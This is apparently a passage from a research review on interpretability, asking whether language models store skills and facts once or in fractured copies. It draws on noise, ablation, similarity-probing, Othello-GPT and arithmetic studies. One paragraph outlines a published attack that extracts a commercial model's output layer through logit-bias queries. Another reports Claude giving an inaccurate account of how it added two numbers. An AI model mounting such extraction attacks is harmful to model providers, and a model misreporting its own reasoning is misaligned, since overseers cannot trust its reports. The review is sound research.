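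Dufour and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out useful structure in the weights near a trained model. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while the trends in *Neural Thickets* extend to 32 billion. They list specialisation among the claims behind the thickets idea but report no test of whether language-model copies that improve at one task get worse at others. Their closest experiment added noise to a vision model and retrained only its final classifier. This improved accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most one point, while adding biases to the classifier's outputs improved it by five to six.

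An experimenter could test the specialisation claim by calculating D for versions of the model that differ only in their logit biases. These versions share one frozen network, so any discordance among them must come from their biases toward particular outputs. If weight noise produced about the same discordance, D would not be evidence of how abilities are organised in the network.

### One push for every input

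Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose a different explanation for why random changes so often help. They argue that a pretrained model already has the abilities a task needs, and that a constant push to its hidden states is usually enough to bring them out. To test this, they split the effect of fine-tuning on a hidden state into an average and a remainder:

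h′(x) − h(x) = F̄ + F̃(x),

where h and h′ are the hidden states before and after fine-tuning, F̄ is the same for every input and F̃(x) varies. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, they kept only the constant part of what LoRA adds at each weight matrix, and this preserved 85% of the improvement on average. They then trained nothing but one constant vector per layer. Average accuracy was 74.6%, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

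On this account, the copies that Gan and Isola found are models that noise happened to push into a useful state. That would explain why such copies are common around well-trained models and rare around small or untrained ones. It also suggests that a specialist copy uses an ability better than the original does, but has no separate set of weights for that ability.

The result is only weak evidence about fracture. A constant push that helps with every question in a task suggests that one common setting affects performance on all of them. But the frozen model still computes everything that differs between two answers, and it could use one procedure or several. The constant push also preserved less of the improvement, 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule such as a letter cipher or a lookup table.

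### Removing the components behind one fact

Random noise disturbs every ability a little, whereas removal switches off chosen components and leaves the rest unchanged. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used removal to test whether a language model stores a fact once or separately for each way of asking about it. For example, a model can be tested on the capital of France with an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, or a true-or-false statement. If the model uses one stored fact for all four formats, removing that fact should lower performance on all of them.

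For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects attention heads and individual units in the layers between them. Gradient descent chose the components by minimising four penalties added together:

- *Necessity.* Switching off the selected components should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance. For the target probability p after removal, the penalty is (p − τ)², where τ is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for a choice of four and 0.5 for true or false.
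- *Sufficiency.* The experimenters replace the subject, such as "France", with meaningless letters and restore only the selected components to their original activity. The model should then give the right answer again.
- *Specificity.* Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- *Sparsity.* The mask should select as few components as possible.

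They trained masks for five kinds of fact, including capitals, official languages and company headquarters, and tested each mask on wordings left out of its training. Training a mask requires full access to the network, so this method is closer to direct inspection than adding random noise is, but it still measures changes in the model's answers.

When OLMo-2-7B was tested on facts about official languages, removing the components for one fact in one format lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Restoring the selected components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the subject was missing. Results were similar in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B.

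The researchers had required the masks for different formats of a fact to have no components in common. When they dropped this requirement, the masks still hardly overlapped. On average, two masks shared about 5% of the units that either one selected, compared with 0.4% for units drawn at random from the same layers.

### The entanglement score

Elhelo and colleagues summarise each mask with an entanglement score:

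Ent = [(1 − target drop) + change on other facts + change in other formats] / 3.

The changes in accuracy on the target, other facts and other formats are each measured as a fraction of the original accuracy, after an adjustment for guessing. A mask that completely removes its target without affecting anything else scores 0. If accuracy falls by 80% on the target and changes by 5% on other facts and 8% on other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.11.

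The average was 0.11 for formats where the model produces the answer and 0.21 for formats where it chooses or judges one. True-or-false questions scored highest, at 0.25. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that formats based on choosing are more entangled.

A mask can get a high score by removing its target weakly, even if it causes little collateral damage. If a mask lowers its target by only 45% and changes other facts and formats by 4% each, it scores (0.55 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.21. Weak removal is worth counting because the specificity penalty may stop a mask from removing its target when the components have other uses. But removal could also be weak because the search missed some components or because the model has backups. Reporting the three parts separately would make these explanations easier to compare.

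### Whether the model stores a fact once

Fractured representations would have separate components for each format, and these results are stronger evidence of fracture than a model's inconsistent answers. Elhelo and colleagues argue that removing part of a shared store should harm a fact in every format, while removing the machinery for reading a format should harm every fact in it. But a mask could remove a little of both, so the results do not completely rule out a single shared store.

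Suppose the correct answer's logit is 8 higher than that of its only rival. Removing some of the weights in the shared store lowers that lead by 5 wherever the fact appears, and removing some of the weights that handle the format lowers it by 5 for every fact in that format.

| Question | Lead after removal | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, same format | −2 | 0.12 |
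| Same fact, other format | 3 | 0.95 |
| Other fact, same format | 3 | 0.95 |
| Other fact, other format | 8 | More than 0.99 |

Only the target fails, although the model stores the fact once. Training a mask for specificity would favour such combinations wherever they exist.

The sufficiency test is harder to explain this way. The parts of the model that read the format should work normally when only the subject is missing, so restoring part of a shared store should help in every format. Elhelo and colleagues found little recovery in formats other than the target, which favours separate storage. In one exception, restoring Gemma-2-27B's components for filling in a blank recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about the same fact, which suggests some sharing.

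They also tested, without removing anything, whether OLMo-3-7B stores the same fact separately for different formats. Using 105 copies of the model saved during training, they recorded when it first recalled each fact reliably in each format. If the model stores each fact only once, then once it knows a fact in one format, it should recall it in another as soon as it can handle that format. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the combinations they could test.

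That figure probably exaggerates the separation. Elhelo and colleagues counted the model as able to handle a format once it answered 25% of the facts in it, so it could still be failing on most of the rest, including facts it already answered correctly in other formats. A model that kept its facts in a single store and gradually got better at reading from it would produce many of the same failures. The differences between formats are more informative. Facts that the model could already produce in an open answer usually appeared in other formats on time, whereas facts it could only pick from a list often did not, which may be because recognising an answer requires less knowledge than producing it.

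### When other components make up the loss

Removal can also make an important component look unimportant. If two components each supply enough evidence for the right answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. A later component can also compensate for the loss of an earlier one by contributing more than usual. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer from a language model could cause another layer to compensate.

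The table gives an invented example in which two components add to the lead of the correct answer.

| Condition | Lead from A | Lead from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A removed, B held at its usual output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing A alone lowers the lead by only 1, from 5 to 4, although A was supplying 4 of the original 5. Holding B at its usual output during the test keeps it from compensating and reveals A's role. Removing A and B together would also help, but a large model has too many possible groups to test them all.

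Most transformers rescale the hidden state before each component processes it, so removing one large contribution can increase the effect of the others. This can compensate for the removal without a dedicated backup, so a strong later response does not prove that the model has a second copy of the missing information.

Something similar to compensation occurs when a model writes out its reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on facts about landmarks. Removing the components for the format in use cut accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% with written reasoning. Removing the components for a different format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning. The figures for different formats are somewhat inflated because they use the most harmful of the other formats for each fact. Even so, the results suggest that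 written reasoning can reach a fact through components that a direct answer does not use.

In fine-tuning experiments, the importance assigned to one part of a weight change can depend heavily on the test used. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of LoRA's change, 85% of the improvement remained, but when they removed that part and kept everything else, 61% still remained. Someone who ran only the removal test would attribute just 39% of the improvement to the constant part. Either part can evidently produce much of the improvement without the other.

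Low sensitivity therefore does not show that a component is irrelevant, and backup components also complicate claims about specificity. Suppose a component helps with a fact in both open and multiple-choice questions, but only the multiple-choice format has a backup. Removing the component would reduce performance only on open questions, so it would look specific to them even though both formats use it. Elhelo and colleagues' masks could contain such components. To check, they suggest excluding the components already found and searching again for another set that supports the same fact in the same format. If repeated searches kept finding such sets, the model would have interchangeable copies as well as, or instead of, a separate store for each format.

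## Reconstructing internal similarity from outputs alone

Adding noise to a model's weights and removing its components both require access to the weights. Someone who can see only the model's outputs can still ask it which things are alike and infer from the answers which items it encodes similarly. Psychologists study human memory this way because they cannot observe a person's concepts directly. With an open language model, researchers can compare the inferred similarities with the model's hidden states.

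### Asking eight models about 5,000 nouns

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks, with more than 17.5 million trials in total.

In the forced-choice task, the model receives a cue word and a list of up to 16 candidates, and must pick the two most related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so every noun appears once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model receives only the cue and writes five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue with different random seeds to collect 630 words, about as many as the 626 from forced choice.

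The answers form a table with a row for each cue and a column for each possible response. Two cues count as similar if their rows are similar. Here is an invented fragment from a forced-choice table, in which 1 means that the model picked the word.

| Cue | farm | river | wing | road | engine | Similarity to duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| goose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
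| truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The last column gives the cosine between each row and the row for "duck". Duck and goose have two words in common, so their cosine is 2 / (√3 × √2), or 0.82.

The researchers first gave less weight to words that a model picked for many cues, such as "farm" here. They then calculated the cosine for every pair of nouns to produce a behavioural similarity matrix.

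To measure similarity inside the model, they placed each noun in a prompt, such as a question about its meaning, and recorded its hidden state at every layer. They subtracted the average hidden state over all nouns and again computed the cosine similarity of each pair. They then correlated these internal similarities with several other sets of similarities across 500,000 pairs. The results in the table are averages over models, layers and four ways of presenting the noun.

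| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models (consensus) | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors learned from web text | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| Hidden states of BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that forced-choice similarity accounts for about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity (0.43² ≈ 0.18). Schiekiera and colleagues describe forced choice as recovering roughly 58% of the consensus's alignment, which is the ratio of 0.43 to 0.74, but the ratio of variation explained is only about a third. Of the five nouns most similar to a given noun according to forced choice, on average only one was among the five most similar in the hidden states.

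### Why forced choice works better

The two tasks collect about the same number of words per cue, but free association produces far fewer different ones. A forced-choice row contains about 600 different nouns, all from the same list of 5,000 used for every cue. A free-association row contains only about 22 different words, because the models kept repeating themselves, and those words aren't limited to a list. If a model answers "duck" with "pond" and "quack", and "goose" with "feather" and "honk", the two rows share no words and their cosine is zero.

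Forced choice also makes the model compare the cue with words it would never produce in free association. Most pairs of nouns are only weakly related, and free association gives almost no information about these pairs. Another result supports this explanation. Compressing the free-association table into fewer dimensions, which merges rare responses, improved its match with the hidden states, while the forced-choice results barely changed.

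A poor match between answers and hidden states can come from the task. The same models scored 0.18 on one task and 0.43 on the other, so neither score measures how well the models organise their concepts.

### Structure that the models share

The consensus, which excludes the model under study, predicts that model's internal similarities far better than the model's own answers do. Someone with seven open models could therefore learn more about an eighth's internal similarities by inspecting those seven than by asking the eighth 1.5 million forced-choice questions. Language models evidently share much of this similarity structure, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

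To measure what the answers add, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on 80% of the nouns and used it to predict hidden-state similarities among the other 20%. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, the mean R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.569. Adding the answers from both tasks raised it by 0.018, to 0.587. Forced choice alone added 0.022 and free association alone added 0.002. The combined gain can be smaller than the gain from forced choice alone because adding a noisy predictor can worsen predictions on new data.

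Forced choice could explain roughly 18% of the variation by itself but adds only about two percentage points to the baseline, so most of what it recovers must already be in the baseline. The gain depends on how the researchers process the hidden states. It fell to 0.004 when they did not subtract the average, and reached 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B when they averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences.

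A classifier given one noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 others identified which model had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But models can differ in answering habits, such as favouring words near the start of a list, and a classifier could use those differences to tell them apart. The regression is better evidence about internal similarity because it tests the answers directly against the hidden states.

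### Dimensions behind odd-one-out judgements

A similarity matrix shows which items are alike but not in what ways. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to recover both in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They used 1,854 everyday objects and 4.7 million questions that people had already answered, each asking which of three objects is the odd one out. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs.

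Their method gives every object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the chance of choosing k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)],

where the dot means multiplying matching weights and adding the results. Suppose duck and goose each have a weight of 2 on an animal dimension, and truck has a weight of 2 on a vehicle dimension. The product for duck and goose is 4 and the other two are 0, so the chance of choosing truck is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2), or 0.96. The method searches for the weights that best predict the actual choices.

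Du and his co-authors kept 66 dimensions for each model. They judged 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret, with labels such as "animal-related" and "food-related". GPT-3.5's dimensions predicted 56.7% of its choices on new questions. Guessing would predict 33.3%, and the highest achievable score was about 65.1% because GPT-3.5's choices were inconsistent.

The method favours tidy dimensions by requiring weights that are mostly near zero and never negative, so tidiness alone does not show that a model's representation is factored. Random representations gave dimensions that nobody could interpret, which suggests that these constraints are not enough to make dimensions meaningful. Still, the dimensions summarise the model's choices, and a model could make the same choices with a much messier internal representation.

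Du and colleagues could not check answers against the hidden states of GPT-3.5 or Gemini, so they ran the check on two open models, using 48 objects. They compared similarities derived from the models' answers, the models' internal features, and people's answers.

| Model | Answers and own features | Answers and people | Features and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
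| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers resembled people's answers much more than its own features. Human-like judgements are therefore weak evidence that a model's features are arranged in a human-like way. The answers and features may differ because answering a question involves further computation, which can emphasise some properties of an object and ignore others, whereas cosine similarity counts every dimension of the features. Features from other layers might also have matched the answers better.

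The study also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. In one comparison of similarity patterns across the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as dimensions from human judgements, and Gemini's about 85% as well. This makes it less likely that the dimensions are an artefact of the task. But the dimensions were inferred from the models' answers, so the comparison doesn't test what happens inside either model.

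### What logits add

A chosen word is a coarse measurement, and the logits behind it contain far more information. With the stored token vectors as the rows of a fixed matrix W, and h as the last hidden state, the logits for a prompt are

logits = W · h.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and hidden states of two numbers. The table shows its logits for three prompts.

| Word | Stored vector | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Prompt C, h = (3, −1) |
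|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| car | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| bus | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

An outsider sees the logits but not the vectors. Each prompt gives a column of five logits, and the column for C is twice the column for A minus the column for B. The logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of the columns for A and B. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a combination of the remaining ones. Here the rank is 2, which shows that the hidden states have two dimensions.

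In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to measure the dimension of commercial models. Rounding errors stop real columns from combining exactly, so they looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each of its main directions. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

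Commercial services did not return all of a model's logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. A large bias lifts four chosen tokens into the top five, along with the token that is normally most likely. Subtracting the bias then gives the difference between each chosen token's logit and that token's logit, and repeating this with other tokens covers the whole vocabulary. For under $20, Carlini and his co-authors extracted the final matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google have since restricted such queries, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits to hide their rank.

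The attack recovers the final matrix only up to an invertible linear map, the same limit that Roeder and colleagues found for hidden states, so it does not determine the angles between hidden states. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle narrow the map to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve the angles, but they have no efficient way to do it. They also see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. Knowing the hidden dimension does not show whether a model's representations are fractured, since two models of the same width can organise their concepts quite differently.

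### From the next token to whole continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked more than one token ahead in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Their matrix has a row for each opening text, or history, and a group of columns for each possible continuation, or future. Each entry is the model's logit for one token after that history followed by that future, adjusted so that the logits for each context average zero.

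The hidden dimension limits the rank of each future's group of columns, but the groups need not be similar to one another. With a hidden dimension of 2,000, two futures could give a rank of 4,000, and every extra future could add more. But Golowich and his co-authors found that matrices of much lower rank approximate the whole table well. In tests with up to 10,000 histories and futures, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most models and about 0.54 for OLMo-7B.

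When α is above ½, an approximation of fixed rank can achieve a given relative accuracy however large the table grows, but when α is below ½, the required rank grows with the table. An untrained OLMo-1B had an α of about 0.37, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

Low rank means that a weighted sum of some histories' rows can approximate another history's row. These relations between rows largely held when the researchers scrambled the futures into nonsense, and they overlapped between models. The researchers also used them to continue a target prompt, by expressing it as a weighted sum of other prompts and combining the model's logits for those prompts. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were, even when the other prompts were nonsense. However, calculating the weights required some queries that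 contained the target prompt.

Each row contains the model's predictions for many possible futures after one history. Comparing rows is therefore similar to the compression test that Vafa and colleagues used on taxi routes, but it measures how much the predictions differ instead of applying a probability cut-off. If a model had separate maps for routes from the north and routes from the south, two routes that reached the same intersection from those directions might have noticeably different rows.

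Low rank alone does not reveal a model's mechanism. Golowich and colleagues prove that any model whose table has rank exactly d gives the same outputs as a much simpler network that stores d numbers and updates them with one linear step per token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence.

### Close together but handled separately

Even a perfect map of internal similarity would be weak evidence about fracture, because a network can represent items similarly but process them with different weights. The V-shaped network is an example, since its two arms have separate outgoing weights, a and b.

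If the inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4, the network's two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each have an average activity of 1. Subtracting that average from each unit's activity and then taking the cosine, as in the study of nouns, gives these similarities.

| Pair of inputs | Outgoing weights in use | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and −0.01 | a for one, b for the other | 1.00 |
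| 0.01 and 4 | a for both | −0.44 |

The nearly identical pair uses separate weights, and the dissimilar pair shares a weight. In a language model, "duck" and "goose" could likewise have similar hidden states while separate components retrieve facts about them. The model could also use a single procedure to compute two sums whose hidden states are far apart.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that similar representations guarantee similar function. It defines representational similarity through the task of reconstructing the input, and its guarantee concerns the information available for other tasks. The later layers of two networks may still use that information differently, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks. Language models with similar representations can also reason differently.

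Similarity judgements are also ambiguous evidence of entanglement. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that when models rate the similarity of whole numbers from 0 to 999, their ratings blend closeness in value with closeness in spelling. For example, 199 is next to 200 in value but closer in spelling to 999, which differs in only one digit. The models may entangle a number's value with its digits, or they may store the two separately and combine them only when they answer. Combining them would be reasonable because the question "How similar are the two numbers?" does not specify the kind of similarity.

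The matrices also have only one row per item, whereas fracture concerns how a model represents one concept across several contexts. An experimenter could ask the model for the same similarity judgements about numbers in shopping problems and in physics problems, then compare the two matrices. If they differed more than matrices from repeated runs in one context, the model might be using separate representations of number, or the context might have changed which kind of similarity seemed relevant. Asking specifically about similarity in value would help separate these explanations.

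## Indirect verdicts checked against direct inspection

Researchers can check an indirect verdict wherever they have studied both a model's outputs and its internals. Most such cases involve board games or arithmetic, where anyone can work out the correct answers and the relevant parts of the network are easier to find.

### A readable board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. They did not give it the rules or the board positions.

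After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model gave an illegal move as its top choice only 0.01% of the time. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, did so 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on data that excluded every game opening on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

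Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while a probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong when reading from the model's best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did not store the board in a simple linear form.

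That conclusion came from testing for the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these reached up to 99.6% accuracy. Direct inspection can therefore also be wrong, so a disagreement with indirect evidence doesn't always mean the indirect test failed.

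Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by changing the hidden states to flip one disc, then comparing the model's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues ran their compression and distinction tests on both original models. The model trained on random games did well, while the championship model treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different ones. Li and colleagues' probes were also more accurate on the random-game model, but the gap was less stark. At the best layer, the championship model's probe misread 9.4% of squares, or about six per board, compared with about one per board for the other model. The championship model seems to have a patchy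 representation of the board, but a failed coherence test could easily suggest that it has none.

A model may also keep only the information about the board that it needs to predict legal moves. In their later work on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues took a model trained on a million Othello games and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

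### Local rules behind the board

A readable board shows what information the model has computed, but not how. The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* investigates how. One rule in the early layers works roughly like this: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when the disc on B4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the error. Many such rules, each covering a small part of the board, can add up to an accurate board, so a model that relies on a bag of heuristics can still have a readable board.

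The model also uses local rules to compute legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and the post identifies 610 units that each recognise a group of patterns for one square almost perfectly. The evidence could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but the post describes this as unlikely.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting each unit with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, the tree explained at least 70% of the variation. The model's accuracy stayed high when the trees' outputs replaced those units, but dropped sharply when the units were removed.

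They also switched off the units for one pattern and measured the change in the model's probability for the square that pattern makes legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so other parts of the model must also support these moves.

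This looks like a clear case of fracture as defined, because the model has separate units for separate squares and directions, while a person states the trapping rule once. But the architecture makes this hard to avoid. Each square is just a token, with no built-in information that C4 is next to B4, and the units that handle one square cannot simply be reused on another in the same layer. A comment under the post points out that even a short program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. A network that did all the checks at once would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Another comment notes that working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, and the model has only eight layers.

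An experimenter could help settle whether the rules have anything in common by teaching the model a new kind of legal move in one corner and testing whether the model also applies it in the other three.

The model may also use a different procedure late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that the model may have a simpler circuit for endgames, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet altering the board still changed the model's endgame predictions in the expected way, so the model may instead make an early guess and refine it using the board. A list of legal moves would not reveal either possibility.

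### Heuristics in ordinary arithmetic

Language models also seem to do arithmetic with many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. It found units that respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of matching answers. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder after division.

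No single unit of this kind determines the answer, but several together can. Switching off the units whose rules applied to a problem reduced the model's accuracy on that problem more than switching off the same number of other important units. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) notes a difficulty with removing units in groups. One or two units may cause most of the effect, or several may affect the same examples, so that removing more of them changes little.

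Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of more interpretable features, traced how those features influence one another, and tested the results by intervening on the original model. One path estimates the sum, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

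When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, so it could learn to give one without using the method. It would probably have given the same explanation whatever it had done internally, so the explanation is almost worthless as evidence. Working that the model writes before the answer is different, because later steps can use earlier ones.

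Claude's two paths do different jobs on the same sum, one estimating the total and the other finding its last digit, so they do not amount to fracture. Fracture would mean having, say, one way of finding the last digit for prices and another for dates. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence against this. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in quite different texts, including a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number.

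The heuristics in the open models are harder to classify, because some apply only to certain ranges of numbers. If addition is one concept, splitting it by range is a form of fracture. But many heuristics contribute to each sum, and each contributes to many sums, so they are not isolated copies of addition. They also depend on the numbers rather than the objects being counted, so they are not evidence that the models use separate procedures to add pencils and chickens.

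### Two ways to add on a clock face

Addition modulo 12 is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that use numbers arranged in a circle.

The clock algorithm adds angles. To add 9 and 5, it starts at 9, turns by the angle for 5 and lands on 2. The pizza algorithm takes the point midway between 9 and 5, which lies on the line from the centre of the clock to 7. The midpoint of any two numbers that add up to 2 on the clock lies on the line joining 1 and 7, so that line represents the answer 2. The lines for all the answers cut the circle into slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

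In the simplest case, with one circle, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30 degrees. Both logits are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza logit also depends on how far apart a and b are. When they are opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information. Real networks avoid this problem by combining several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

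Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine between the gradients of a logit with respect to the vectors for a and b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of those vectors, so the two gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In the clock algorithm, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)).

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: logit of 2 | Pizza: logit of 2 | Clock: gradient cosine | Pizza: gradient cosine |
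|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Undefined |

*Distance irrelevance* needs only the outputs. Let L(i, j) be the logit of the correct answer to i + j, and p the modulus. Then

q = [(1/p) Σ_d std L(i, i + d)] / std L(i, j),

where the standard deviation on top covers all i for a fixed distance d, and the one below covers all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance explains most of the variation in the correct logit, as in the pizza algorithm. A value near 1 means that distance hardly matters. In the main pair of networks, the one identified as pizza had a gradient symmetricity of about 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of about 0.17. The one identified as clock scored about 0.33 and 0.85. Inspection of the circuits supported these labels.

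Later work disputes that the networks use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network combine several coarse clues about the answer, none sufficient alone. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied whole groups of units together and found that the two kinds of network had equivalent representations. The measures had detected a real difference in how the logits vary, but that difference does not necessarily mean the algorithms differ. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm can depend on how detailed the description is.

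### Signs of unification

Networks trained on modular arithmetic can also replace memorised answers with a general algorithm during grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in the division network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learned for addition modulo 113, then measured how much of the network's performance came from that algorithm at each point in training.

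The network memorised its training problems within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over roughly the next 8,000 passes, it steadily developed the general algorithm but still performed poorly on new problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose sharply only as it removed what it had memorised. For most of that time, someone judging the network by its answers alone would have concluded that it could only memorise.

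Grokking shows that ordinary training can unify a skill without new data. In this experiment, grokking depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and so favours one compact algorithm over thousands of memorised answers. The network also saw the same few thousand problems thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text far less often. The result so far makes unification in language models plausible, but does not show how common it is.

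The evidence of unification across languages is more direct. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with separate features that set the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

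Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This fits the idea that larger models unify more of what they learn, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in ways other than size.

### Moral value, grammar and price

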